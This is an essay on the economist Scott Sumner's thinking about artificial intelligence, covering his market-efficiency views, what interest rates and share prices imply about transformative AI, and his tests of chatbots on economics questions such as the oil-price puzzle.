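# Scott Sumner on artificial intelligence: markets, growth and risk

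## Sumner's career and his trust in asset prices

Scott Sumner (born 1955) is an American monetary economist, best known for arguing that central banks should target steady growth in total spending instead of a rate of inflation. In recent years he has also written about artificial intelligence (AI), mostly in short, scattered blog posts. His topics are growth, jobs, the risk of human extinction, what financial markets imply about AI's future, and how well chatbots answer economics questions. He brings to the subject a readiness to believe asset prices over experts, which he developed decades before ChatGPT.

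Sumner grew up in Madison, took his first degree at the University of Wisconsin and went on to a PhD at the University of Chicago, largely because he admired Milton Friedman. He taught at Bentley University, near Boston, from 1982 to 2015. In December 2024 he told the economist Tyler Cowen, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Scott Sumner on Monetary Rules, Blooming Late, and the Death of Cinema*, that he finished his dissertation just before Bentley was going to fire him, and that the university later turned him down for tenure because he had published too little. He got tenure on a second application and did most of his research afterwards. After Bentley, he spent seven years at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, until he announced his retirement in September 2022 in *Not a workaholic, but persistent*.

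He gained a wider audience through blogging. On 16 September 2008, the day after the bank Lehman Brothers failed, the Federal Reserve (the Fed, America's central bank) left its interest rate at 2%. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, later called the decision a mistake. Sumner wrote in *A long strange trip* (2024) that the meeting "radicalized" him, and he started The Money Illusion on 2 February 2009. *A long strange trip* was also the blog's last post, on 1 September 2024. A day later, in *A question for anti utilitarians* (2024), he introduced its replacement, a Substack newsletter called The Pursuit of Happiness. He had also written for the group blog EconLog since January 2014, and Econlib's *EconLog Archive* dates his farewell there to 25 August 2025.

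### Total spending and the traders' forecast

Nominal GDP (NGDP) is total spending on a country's output, not adjusted for inflation. Under a nominal GDP target, the central bank chooses a growth path for that spending and loosens or tightens money to keep to it. Sumner wants the target to apply to the level of spending, so that the bank has to make up any shortfall after a bad year. The bank can choose the path by adding inflation and real growth rates. In *The Greenspan rule is still telling the Fed to hike*, Lars Christensen (2026), an economist of the same school, adds 2% for inflation to a little over 2.5% for real growth and gets about 4.5% a year for American consumer spending.

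Sumner emphasizes total spending because people sign contracts in money. Wages adjust slowly and most debts don't adjust at all, so when total spending drops, employers struggle to pay their workers and borrowers struggle to repay. In the interview with Cowen, he put nominal GDP growth at 5% a year before the 2008 slump and at −3% during it, and he blamed that swing for most of the lost output. He saw the banking crisis as mainly a symptom. Cowen, however, thought real output might well have fallen by a few percent anyway, in which case steady spending would have meant inflation of about 5%, while Sumner expected no more than 2% or 3%. Cowen also worried that the theory is close to circular. Sumner replied that real and nominal GDP can move in opposite directions, as they did when Zimbabwe had a recession and hyperinflation at the same time. He therefore thought it meaningful when they move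 together.

Most economists remain unpersuaded by Sumner's account of 2008. They point to the housing bubble, bad mortgages and reckless banks. In *A chat with ChatTMI*, Sumner added that an outstanding critic would also raise the zero bound, the difficulty of stimulating an economy once interest rates have reached zero.

A central bank with a spending target has to set policy without being able to observe next year's spending. Sumner considers interest rates a poor guide, because low rates are often the after-effect of money that was too tight and pushed inflation down, even though they look like easy money. He would have central banks set up a futures market in nominal GDP, where traders buy and sell contracts whose payout depends on actual total spending, and adjust policy until the traders expect the target to be met. If prices in that market implied growth of 2% against a target of 4.5%,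 the bank would ease at once, without waiting for a recession to appear in the statistics.

Sumner's confidence in traders comes partly from reading old newspapers. For his research on the Great Depression, he read many years of the New York Times from the 1920s and 1930s to see how people interpreted events before they knew the outcome. Some experts of the day, for example, expected Hitler to moderate his views as he got closer to power. The research led to *The Midas Paradox* (2015), which, according to its publisher, the Independent Institute, explains the course of the Depression through gold, wages and financial markets. In *Whereof one can*, an EconLog post of January 2018, Sumner wrote that market reactions to policy shocks in those years were "much more perceptive" than expert opinion, including that of Friedman and Anna Schwartz, who wrote the standard monetary history of the period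 with three decades of hindsight.

It is hard to know how reliable this finding is. Judging whether traders or experts read a policy correctly requires knowing what the policy did, and for that Sumner presumably relied on his own account of the Depression. A historian with a different account might judge them differently. The finding also concerns sudden policy decisions, which traders could price within hours or days, and success at that doesn't guarantee success with slower, less familiar developments.

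### Why Sumner denies that bubbles exist

The efficient market hypothesis holds that asset prices already reflect available information, so nobody can reliably beat the market. Prices can still turn out to be wrong. A share that costs $50 the year before its company goes bankrupt was overpriced in hindsight, but this counts against the hypothesis only if people could have known it at the time. Sumner has invested his own savings in line with the hypothesis, by buying index funds (which hold the whole market) and leaving them alone.

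He goes further than many economists would and denies that bubbles exist. In ordinary use, a bubble is a price that shoots up and then collapses, and nobody disputes that this happens. *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), an article in the Chicago Fed's journal, starts from the economic historian Charles Kindleberger's observation that many financial crises followed that pattern. Sumner objects that the word, in this sense, doesn't help anyone decide what to buy, because nearly every price looks wrong afterwards. In a comment on Econlib (2016), he cited the Nobel laureate Eugene Fama and insisted that "bubble" is an empty term unless it means irrational pricing. He later added that people must be able to recognise a bubble while it is happening. If they can, funds that avoid bubbles should reliably outperform index funds, and he sees no evidence that they do.

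His best illustration is in *99 lead balloons*, an EconLog post of August 2023, where Sumner imagines Cowen calling a bubble in 99 different assets and being right each time, as every one goes to zero. The hundredth asset is Bitcoin, which Cowen really did call a bubble in 2013, when its price was about $30. An investor who ignored all the warnings and put $30 into each of the 100 assets would have invested $3,000 and lost 99 of the stakes. But the $30 in Bitcoin would have grown almost a thousandfold in ten years, to nearly $30,000, about ten times the total investment. Cowen's advice would therefore have been bad even though 99 of his 100 calls were right, because an investor who followed it would have avoided the 99 losses but missed a much larger gain.

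If anything, the example includes too few failures. A tenfold gain in ten years is a return of about 26% a year, and if buyers knew that such baskets returned that much, they would bid up the prices until the bargain disappeared. At a more ordinary 10% a year, $3,000 grows to roughly $7,800 in ten years. A basket can match that if only about one in 385 of its bets rises a thousandfold, even if the rest become worthless. So a perfectly efficient market in long shots would have many collapses.

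Sumner had made the same point in *Chesterton's Fence and stock prices* in January 2021, when shares in the video-game retailer GameStop had just soared. A share can be very likely to fall and still be fairly priced, because its value includes the small chance of an enormous gain. He suspected that GameStop and the other shares in that surge would crash, but he still would not call them a bubble.

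Rajat, a reader of *99 lead balloons*, pointed out that the calculation works only if all 100 assets had the potential to rise a thousandfold, which no one could know in advance. If Bitcoin is replaced with Sydney property, which only doubled, the $3,000 falls to $60. Sumner accepted that the example was artificial and worked best when the failures were as speculative as Bitcoin. He said he would have been "really impressed" if Cowen had made 99 correct calls in a row against companies like Ford and Boeing.

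There is also some tension in how Sumner uses the Bitcoin story. In 2021 he called it "an absolutely crushing blow" to bubble theories, worth a thousand data points. In 2023, when another reader asked whether Cowen had just been unlucky, Sumner agreed, and compared the call to predicting that a neighbour would never win the lottery just before the neighbour won it. But if Cowen was just unlucky, his case is weak evidence about bubble-callers in general. In the same comments, Sumner takes the more careful position that no single case settles the matter and only a systematic record would. He says he would change his mind if funds that invest on bubble theories consistently beat index funds.

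### The crashes he cannot explain

The size of the swings in asset prices is an obvious objection to Sumner's view. *Whereof one can* was a reply to a reader, Matthew Waters, who asked how the NASDAQ, the American share index heavy in technology companies, could have been priced efficiently when it fell by about 75% after 2000 and then rose by half in a single year. The crash of October 1987, when American shares lost a fifth of their value within days, is even harder to explain, because no news that month seems nearly large enough to have caused it.

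Sumner conceded that the hypothesis does not explain either crash well and that he had no better explanation. He advised keeping quiet about such facts rather than inventing a theory of bubbles to explain them. Share values, he wrote, might be highly sensitive to things that economists don't understand.

Another reader, Luis Pedro Coelho, suggested a possible source of this sensitivity. A company is worth roughly the sum of its future profits, discounted because money later is worth less than money now. If profits grow at a constant rate for ever, that sum equals next year's profit divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. With a discount rate of 8% and growth of 6%, the company is worth 50 times next year's profit. With growth of 4%, it is worth only 25 times. Prices can therefore swing violently without irrationality, because a small change in investors' guesses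 about the distant future has a large effect. But this does not show that investors in 1987 had a good reason to change their guesses over a weekend.

The objection Sumner takes most seriously comes from the economist Robert Shiller, who found that when share prices are high relative to company earnings, returns over the following decades tend to be poor. This seems to offer a way to spot overvaluation. Sumner replies that the pattern looks useful in theory but has not produced good advice. Shiller called shares overvalued in 1996 and again in 2011, and Sumner, who ignored the 2011 warning, did very well. Kevin Guo, a finance student, offered a second defence in the comments. Prices are low in recessions, when people fear for their jobs and few can bear more risk, so the high returns that follow may just compensate investors for buying at a frightening time.

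I find Sumner less convincing on the technology shares of 2000. He noted that people who bought when the NASDAQ was at 3,500 to 4,000 had seen it pass 7,200 by January 2018, so the prices of 2000 no longer looked obviously mad. But the 2018 price also reflects 18 years of events that no buyer in 2000 could have foreseen, and the conclusion changes with the end date chosen.

A reader named Dylan calculated that someone who bought at the peak waited 15 years to break even and earned about 4% a year over 23 years.

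In *The Midas Paradox*, Sumner chides pundits who blamed the Fed for missing a housing bubble that traders had missed too. Callahan (2016), in *What Is Scott Sumner Thinking Here?*, objected that traders could never detect a bubble in their own market, because doing so would prevent it. Sumner's comparison of funds avoids this problem because it tests only whether some investors can see what the rest cannot. It may still miss one kind of bubble that Callahan lists, a prisoner's dilemma in which each investor acts sensibly as an individual but the group ends up worse off. An investor could recognise such a bubble and still lose money by betting against it too early.

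Some investors offer rules for spotting bubbles as they happen. Grantham (2026), in *Valuing AI*, counts any asset class as a bubble once its price stands two standard deviations above its long-term trend after inflation, and by that rule the American stock market had long been in one. The economist Owen Lamont, in an interview that Fortune (2026) published within days of Grantham's essay, looks for four signs: overvaluation, widespread belief in a bubble, money pouring in, and companies rushing to issue new shares. He found the first three but few new share issues, and concluded that the market, AI shares included, was not in a bubble. The two specialists applied explicit rules to the same market and disagreed, roughly as Sumner would have predicted.

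### Reasoning from a price change

Sumner trusts prices, but he warns against predicting what will follow a price change without first asking what caused it. His maxim is "Never reason from a price change." Interest rates, for example, may rise because the central bank is tightening credit or because businesses expect a boom and want to borrow, and these two causes lead to opposite forecasts. The same caution applies to using interest rates as evidence about AI, and to the oil-price question he puts to chatbots.

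He traces the idea to a 1989 paper with Steve Silver on real (inflation-adjusted) wages. Economists had argued over whether real wages rise or fall in a boom. Sumner and Silver found that they fall when demand drives the boom and rise when supply does. Sumner told Cowen that he has since caught prominent economists making the error and has probably made it himself.

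## What interest rates and share prices say about AI

Economists call AI transformative if it would speed up economic growth many times over or threaten human survival. People who expected such AI would change how much they save, so interest rates should move years before the technology arrives. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used this idea to infer investors' beliefs about AI from interest rates. Sumner took up their argument in May 2026. He calls Basil Halperin, a monetary economist at the University of Virginia, his favourite young macroeconomist.

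### Riches and ruin

The argument is about real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. Most people like to spread their spending evenly over time, so someone who expects to be rich in ten years has little reason to save today. Someone who expects everyone to be dead by then has no reason to save either. When fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to offer higher rates. The prospect of an AI utopia or an AI catastrophe therefore pushes real rates up.

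A standard formula in macroeconomics captures both effects:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly extinction risk + (growth rate × aversion to uneven consumption)

Impatience is the return people would want for waiting a year to spend money, even if they expected to be no richer by then. Aversion to uneven consumption measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes worth less to a person as they get richer. If it equals 1, doubling someone's spending halves the value of their next dollar.

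If impatience is 1% and aversion is 1, ordinary growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%. Explosive growth, which economists usually define as 30% a year or more, would double incomes in under three years. If investors were certain of 30% growth, the rate would be 31%. If growth stayed at 2% but humanity faced a 3% risk of extinction each year, the rate would be 6%.

Uncertainty makes the calculation slightly harder. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that growth will be 30% next year, and otherwise it will be 2%. Average growth is then 4.8%, which suggests an interest rate of 5.8%, but the correct rate is about 5.5%. An extra dollar is worth less to people if growth is 30%, so lenders give that outcome less weight.

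Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared such figures with actual rates in the January 2023 online essay that preceded the paper. The American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. Real rates in their data had never gone above 5%. Either investors were right and transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or the bond market was badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise. Sumner believes markets are efficient, so he has to accept that investors were right.

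The paper also checks whether growth and interest rates move together in practice. Its best measure of real rates comes from inflation-linked bonds, whose payouts rise with prices, so it doesn't have to estimate what inflation investors expected. For a larger sample of 89 countries, it subtracts professional forecasters' inflation predictions from ordinary bond yields. In the tests that compare changes in expected growth with changes in real rates, an extra percentage point of growth went with a rise of between 0.2 and 1 point in the real rate, and 0.53 on average. At that average, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would add about 15 points to the real rate.

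That calculation extrapolates far beyond the data, since no country in the sample expected anything like 30% growth. In most of the tests, expected growth also explained less than a tenth of the movement in rates. And the formula does poorly in ordinary times. It gives 3% for an economy growing at 2%, but the American 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% in 2022. With errors that large, only a very large AI effect would be noticeable.

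### What Sumner made of it

Sumner was responding to the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast interview recorded on 31 March. Halperin put the 30-year real rate that morning at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the normal range. He thought AI might well bring something like the late-1990s boom, with AI companies making a lot of money, and that growth could accelerate much more in the long run. But he saw no sign that investors expected 30% growth in the next five or ten years, or perhaps even the next twenty.

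On 10 May, Sumner (2026) relayed this conclusion without objection in *Basil Halperin on eclectically optimal policy*. He praised Halperin's "excellent intuition" about which macroeconomic models are plausible. He also mentioned economists who think an AI boom might lower interest rates, but said he found their assumptions about income distribution implausible.

This support is fairly thin, because Sumner judged the rival models in one sentence, without naming them or explaining what was wrong with their assumptions. His confidence in Halperin's judgement may also come partly from their agreement on monetary policy, since both favour targeting nominal GDP. Still, the choice between the models matters a great deal, because if AI can lower interest rates, low rates are not evidence that investors doubt it.

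### Could AI lower interest rates?

Sumner may have had in mind a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, though that is a guess. The abstract appeared that same month in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog Tyler Cowen co-writes. In Maresca's model, AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

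This result comes from dropping the assumption that everyone gains equally from AI. In the model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. Others expect to be worse off, so they save more and buy safe bonds, and their demand sets the bond price. A worker who fears losing a job to AI has good reason to save, even if the economy as a whole is growing fast.

Chow and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection. They argued that asset prices reflect investors roughly in proportion to their wealth, so if only a small elite became very rich, its wish to spend sooner would dominate. They also doubted that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. The second point is weaker against Maresca, whose scenario has the economy growing by 11%. If Sumner's objection resembles theirs, it is more convincing for explosive growth than for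 a merely very fast boom.

AI could also lower rates for a reason unrelated to inequality. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) quotes the writer Nicholas Decker, who points out that growth brings new and better goods as well as more of the old ones. If AI makes it possible to buy an extra twenty years of healthy life in 2040, a dollar in 2040 may be worth more than a dollar now, even to someone who is much richer by then. People would then save more, and rates would fall.

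In the Future of Life Institute's September 2025 podcast *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin called the problem one of the two or three best arguments against his thesis. He borrowed an illustration from the economist Philip Trammell, in which a member of Genghis Khan's horde with money to spare could buy little except another horse. Halperin replied that new goods have appeared throughout history and fast growth has still come with high interest rates. He added that people in a booming economy might be rich enough to afford the new medicine without having saved for it. He admitted that AI could be unusually good at producing new kinds of goods, and that economists don't know how much past growth came from them.

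The most direct evidence on the direction of the effect comes from *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026). Andrews and Farboodi tracked US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed down for about six weeks.

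Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by whether they led users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, to expect general AI sooner. The falls in yields clustered around the releases that did. To see whether chance could explain the pattern, they compared the real dates with random dates from the same year. Yields also still fell when they left out up to three releases at a time.

On the usual theory, yields should have risen. A simple model like the one above can explain the falls only if investors cut their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points per release, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. It is hard to see why good news about AI progress would lead them to do either. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations in which investors come to expect faster growth. The gains may go to people who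 save a lot, as well as to the shareholders in Maresca's model, or faster growth may make government debt look safer.

The same fall in yields has supported opposite answers to whether markets believe in transformative AI. An earlier version of the paper also found falling yields, but Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) introduced it with the single word "No". According to the 2026 version, the falls are a sign that investors may take transformative AI seriously.

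The size of the effect is also puzzling. If each of the 30 releases had permanently lowered long-term yields by a tenth of a percentage point, yields would have fallen by three points in total. Instead, the 30-year real yield rose by more than a point between the end of 2022 and March 2026. Either something else was pushing yields up strongly, or the falls faded after the weeks that Andrews and Farboodi tracked. Even so, their result is a problem for Sumner, because anyone who dismisses the models in which AI lowers rates needs another explanation for why yields fall when AI news is good.

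### How much a low rate rules out

Even if Sumner is right about the models and the formula holds, a modest interest rate doesn't rule out a small chance of enormous change, because such a chance barely affects long-term bond yields.

A 10% chance that 30% growth starts now and continues adds about 2.5 points to the rate on a one-year loan, but only about 0.35 points to the rate on a 30-year bond. After 30 years of such growth, people would be thousands of times richer, so the bond's payout would be worth almost nothing to them. A buyer today treats the bond as having a 10% chance of being worthless and pays about 10% less for it. Spread over 30 years, that discount is roughly a third of a point a year. A 10% chance of extinction early in the bond's life has the same effect. A 50% chance of either outcome adds only about 2.3 points to the 30-year rate.

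If AI had caused the entire rise in the 30-year real rate from 1.6% to 2.75%, then by the same calculation investors would have raised their estimate of the chance of transformation by nearly 30 percentage points. Halperin thinks central banks' fight against inflation probably explains most of the rise in rates since the pandemic, and he may well be right. But the level of the rate can't show that investors put the chance at zero rather than, say, 10%.

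Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, reach a similar conclusion from company spending. Five American technology firms spent about $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and planned to spend roughly twice as much in 2026. Wachter and Wachter calculate how much AI would have to raise productivity to justify this spending, and get expected long-run growth of about 7% a year, with a wide range of possible outcomes. If that growth were certain, the formula would put the interest rate five percentage points higher than at 2% growth. In their model, the safe rate rises by only half a point, while the extra return on shares rises by about three points.

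The average is high because it includes a few huge booms, when a safe bond is least useful. People buy safe bonds mainly in case AI disappoints. The 7% figure depends on the firms' managers not overspending, which people who talk about an AI bubble doubt. But it shows that investors could expect AI to more than double the growth rate without much change in the price of safe bonds.

This does not refute Halperin's own claim, which is narrow. He told the Mercatus interviewer, David Beckworth, that investors don't seem to be predicting explosive growth "with any strong degree of confidence", and that even growth of 5% would be hard to detect in interest rates. Sumner's summary, that markets do not expect explosive growth within a decade or two, is fair if "expect" means "think likely". It does not follow that investors consider such growth impossible, or that they expect AI to be an ordinary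 technology.

### What AI shares can add

A small chance of a vast gain can make up much of a share's price, because a share can rise a thousandfold, as in Sumner's story of the hundred assets, while a bond pays at most a fixed sum. But it is hard to work out what kind of gain investors have in mind.

Faster growth doesn't necessarily raise share prices. The company in the earlier example had a discount rate of 8% and growth of 6%, and that two-point gap made it worth 50 times next year's profit. If AI raises expected growth to 7%, interest rates rise too, which raises the discount rate. If aversion to uneven consumption is 1, the discount rate goes to 9%, the gap stays at two points and the shares are still worth 50 times profit. If aversion is 2, the discount rate goes to 10% and the multiple drops to 33. If it is 0.5, the multiple rises to 67. According to Chow and colleagues, macroeconomists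 often assume a figure above 1 and finance specialists a figure below it, so the two groups disagree about whether faster expected growth raises share prices.

Extinction would make every share worthless. A government might also seize a company that built transformative AI, or the company might have no publicly traded shares. Halperin noted in 2025 that shares in Nvidia, which makes the chips on which most AI runs, had risen about 1,000% since the January 2023 essay. Investors clearly came to expect enormous chip sales, but those sales could occur in a boom like that of the late 1990s as well as in an economy growing by 30% a year.

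Sumner denies that bubbles exist, and his view of AI shares can only be inferred from that general position. He would have to treat their prices as the best available estimate of what the companies are worth. He could still agree that the shares are likely to crash, as he did about GameStop in 2021. By his reasoning, a crash would not prove that the people now calling AI a bubble were right, because their advice has to beat an index fund over many such calls.

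### Betting on doom

A more basic doubt is whether fear of AI can affect prices at all. A trader who knows that a company will fail can profit by betting against its shares, but one who knows that humanity will end in 2035 cannot collect winnings in 2036. Winnings would be almost as useless in a world of unlimited wealth. The trader can profit only earlier, by betting that interest rates will rise as other people come to share the fear. If others never share it, the bet fails even though the fear was correct.

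The trader could save less, but world interest rates would move only if many millions of people did the same. The bond market would then reflect the beliefs of ordinary savers. Sumner trusts it because he thinks well-informed traders correct everyone else's mistakes, and that reason would no longer apply.

An investor could already have made this early profit by betting against a 30-year inflation-linked bond at the end of 2022. A bond that made a single payment at the end of its term would have lost more than a fifth of its value after inflation by March 2026. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Halperin mentioned Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose hedge fund reportedly managed $1.5 billion and who expected rates to rise as bond traders recognised the importance of AI. But Halperin also accepted that markets are worse at correcting errors when bets against them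 take years to pay off. Four years before an American presidential election, for example, hopeless candidates can trade at unreasonably high prices because few people want to tie up their money betting against them.

Cowen has pressed people who worry about AI to say what they would buy or sell. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) replied in September that most of the investment advice he had heard from them was optimistic. They had told him to buy Nvidia, and some recommended options that pay off only if the whole stock market soars. They believe that AI will be enormously powerful and that this brings some risk of extinction. An investor can act only on the first belief, so they make much the same investments as the enthusiasts. In Yglesias's view, the true opposite of their position is that AI is all a bubble.

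He admitted that the overlap was a little embarrassing for the worriers. It also makes it harder to learn about extinction risk from share prices, because if investors who fear AI and those who welcome it buy the same shares, a high price doesn't show which group is right. Interest rates have the same limitation, since both hopes and fears raise them.

### Is this reasoning from a price change?

Sumner's warning against reasoning from a price change ought to make him careful with this evidence. Real interest rates can rise because investors expect a transformation, because central banks are fighting inflation or because companies are borrowing to build data centres. Halperin said Meta had just sold about $27 billion of bonds, and he thought such borrowing was probably already pushing rates up. When the Future of Life Institute's interviewer asked how anyone would know whether AI had caused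 a rise, Halperin said there was no definitive way. He suggested checking whether other prices, such as Nvidia's shares, were consistent with that explanation.

Chow and colleagues mostly avoid the error, because they argue from the absence of a rise. They can conclude that investors are not certain of 30% growth without knowing why the rate is 2.75%. Certainty would push the rate above 30%, and no ordinary force could offset that. But a one-in-ten chance adds only a third of a point, which extra savings from an ageing population could easily cancel out. To detect a belief that weak, an economist would first have to explain the rest of the interest rate, and Sumner's warning would then apply in full.

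Andrews and Farboodi come closer to what Sumner recommends, since they start with an event and then look at the price. But a new AI model can change several beliefs at once. Sumner and Silver could distinguish the two kinds of boom in their work on wages, whereas Andrews and Farboodi concede that their data cannot separate the possible reasons yields fell.

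## Sumner's tests of chatbots on economics

Sumner first tried ChatGPT in February 2023. In a post on Econlib, he described asking it what happens to the quantity of oil consumed when oil prices rise, a question that tempts people to reason from a price change and that students usually get wrong. ChatGPT also got it wrong, because it assumed that people would use less. He has since put the question to newer models, asked chatbots about his own theory of the 2008 recession, and argued with Tyler Cowen over whether one of them is a good economist. His opinion of chatbots has risen a great deal, mostly in 2026.

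### The oil question

When the price of oil rises, consumption can rise or fall, depending on why the price rose. Suppose the world uses 100 million barrels a day at $80 a barrel, and each 10% rise in the price makes consumers buy 1% less and producers pump 1% more. If a war shuts down 4% of supply, the price has to rise by about 20%, to $96, before sales match production again, at 98 million barrels. If a boom makes consumers want 4% more oil at every price, the price also rises to $96, but consumption rises to 102 million. Someone who knows only that oil went from $80 to $96 can't tell which of these happened. Kenneth Duda, a reader, added a third case in the comments, in which general inflation raises all prices together and consumption doesn't change.

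As a hint, Sumner then told ChatGPT to assume that the market was in equilibrium, where production equals consumption. ChatGPT replied that consumption and production would move in opposite directions. That is impossible, because two quantities that are equal before and after a change must move together. If production were 102 million barrels a day and consumption were 98 million, four million barrels a day would go unsold and the price would fall.

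ChatGPT's first answer, "people use less", could be defended as usually true, because supply disruptions cause most swings in the oil price. Sumner therefore asked about new houses, where changes in demand cause most price swings. ChatGPT again associated high prices with low sales, though Sumner pointed out that this was wrong for the American housing boom and bust of 2000 to 2010.

Sumner also asked ChatGPT several questions about monetary policy and interest rates, and its answers were inconsistent. Looser money can lower rates at first, but if people expect it to cause inflation, lenders demand higher rates to compensate. Sumner thought ChatGPT should have said the effect is ambiguous. He admitted that one of his questions forced it to pick a direction, but considered its answer to an open-ended version arguably worse.

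He graded ChatGPT "a B student in a college economics course". He also insisted that the post was about economics and not about ChatGPT, which he found impressive and expected to improve. ChatGPT had learned from what people write about economics, so he took its mistakes as a sign of what the writers misunderstand. As support, he pointed out that he could predict its failures from those of his students. The economist Arnold Kling agreed in the comments, and blamed teachers who hurry on to advanced topics before students have grasped that the market determines price and quantity together. (Sumner also took some reassurance from the mistakes about the danger of AI.)

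### Coaching a B student

Sumner repeated the oil question in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3, and reported in Econlib's *A chat with Claude 3* (2024) that it also failed. After he specified that the market "remains in equilibrium", Claude did better but assumed without basis that supply had fallen. When asked, it could explain the fallacy of reasoning from a price change, even though it had just committed it. It also got the effect of monetary expansion backwards, claiming that it would lower expected inflation.

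A reader named William objected that the question was a trick. He argued that if someone asks whether a shop will sell less milk after doubling the price, nobody replies that demand must have surged. Sumner answered that he was asking about an observed price rise in the real world, and that a good student would list what the outcome depends on. William's objection has some merit for the first version of the question, since in everyday speech "if the price rises" often means that a seller raised it. But the answers about equilibrium are wrong on any reading.

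Duda and others got correct answers by asking the chatbots whether they had reasoned from a price change. Sumner replied that only someone who already knew the answer could give that hint. He wondered whether AIs would ever be clever enough to see past the bad reasoning in the documents they learn from.

### The argument over o1

In Marginal Revolution's *o1 explains why you should not dismiss Fischer Black*, Cowen published an essay on inflation by o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. He called the model "a very good economist" and challenged readers to stump it. Sumner took up the challenge in *Gell-Mann Amnesia and AI*, a December 2024 post on Econlib. He couldn't find o1, so he used 4o mini, a much weaker OpenAI model. It failed the oil question even after several hints, and said consumption was falling and production was rising in a market at equilibrium.

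Readers then ran the question on o1, which answered correctly and explained both causes. One reader timed it at 16 seconds. Sumner added a correction to the post and wrote that this was "good to see". Another reader, Vaidas Urba, tried OpenAI's 4o model four times, adding a request to avoid the fallacy, and got three perfect answers and one good one. Sumner's own posts include only one run of each prompt, so they don't show how much a model's answers vary.

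The correct answer doesn't quite prove that o1 could reason beyond its sources, because Duda's full solution had been on the web since February 2023, and o1 may have learned from that page or others like it. But the smaller o1-mini still gave the wrong answer, so having such pages online was evidently not enough to ensure a correct one.

Sumner had a separate complaint about o1's essay. Cowen had asked the model to explain why economists find inflation hard to predict, and why this has led them to reject monetarism, the school that explains inflation by the quantity of money. According to the essay, measures of the money supply were once dependable guides to inflation but later failed because of shifts in the velocity of money, the growth of lending outside banks, and global financial flows.

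Sumner objected to this list with an equation:

V = PY/M

M is the quantity of money, P the price level and Y real output, so PY is nominal GDP. V, or velocity, is how many times a year the average dollar pays for something in GDP. If spending is $20 trillion and the money supply is $10 trillion, velocity is 2. If the money supply grows to $12.5 trillion while spending stays the same, velocity falls to 1.6. Velocity is the link between money and spending, so saying that the link changed because velocity changed is circular. Lending outside banks might explain why velocity moved, so it belongs in a separate sentence. The essay's main conclusion could still hold after this correction, but a teacher would be right to mark the passage down.

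He also thought the essay's points about supply chains, unions and consumer habits were padding, since none of these had made inflation harder to predict. It also omitted what he considered the main reason the link had weakened. The Fed now pays banks interest on the reserves they hold with it, and interest rates have spent years near zero, so banks have less reason to lend out newly created money.

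Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *o1 is still doing well on monetary economics* (2024) that Sumner was "spooked" by the machine, like the chess champion Garry Kasparov. He reported that o1 got the oil question right, and argued that Sumner had graded the essay on the wrong issue, mostly discussing whether inflation had become harder to predict when the question was why it is hard to explain today. Cowen also thought o1 was closer than Sumner to the research consensus, which treats interest on reserves as a one-time problem for forecasters. He added that Sumner had offered no better theory of inflation.

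The complaint about the wrong issue is weak, because o1's essay refers to the "increasing complexity and unpredictability of inflation". Cowen's point about the consensus is stronger, but Sumner could agree with it. He had argued since 2023 that chatbots reproduce what economists believe, and he objected that some of those beliefs are false. Cowen considered a chatbot a good economist here if it represented the profession well, while Sumner wanted it to be right about money. The essay Sumner was judging was written to explain why economists had rejected ideas close to his own.

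Urba thought Cowen's prompt had asked o1 for an editorial with a fixed conclusion. He instead asked o1 to argue for and against Sumner's school, market monetarism, and then give a verdict. Sumner said he could argue both sides much better, but that the answer was better than many economics students could give.

### Knowledge without understanding

Sumner accepted that o1 had more knowledge than he did. He compared it to the New York Times, which also has more knowledge than he does but seems less impressive when it covers his own field. The post's title refers to "Gell-Mann amnesia", the habit of noticing a newspaper's errors on a familiar subject and then trusting it on everything else. He thought the AIs lacked the ability to see the essence of a problem.

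He wasn't sure he could define this ability. Perhaps understanding doesn't exist, he wrote, and people only fool themselves into thinking they have it. He also imagined a superintelligence mocking his writing as he mocked the chatbots. In *The artificial macroeconomist*, he thinks such a system will probably surpass him at macroeconomics. He had touched on a similar problem in *The Wittgenstein test*, a November 2023 Econlib post. It quotes the writer Gwern, who asked people sceptical that language models have agency to say how the models would behave if they did. Sumner took no position and used the idea to discuss trade and inflation.

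Sumner's posts do contain a workable test. In March 2024 he said a B student can memorise a concept but often can't apply it in a new situation. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, had already produced some evidence on this with a full exam. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan reported that ChatGPT got a D on his autumn 2022 labour economics exam. He then bet publicly that no AI would get A's on five of six of his exams by January 2029. Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100, an A and what would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan did not concede the bet, but gave himself only a 10–15% chance of winning.

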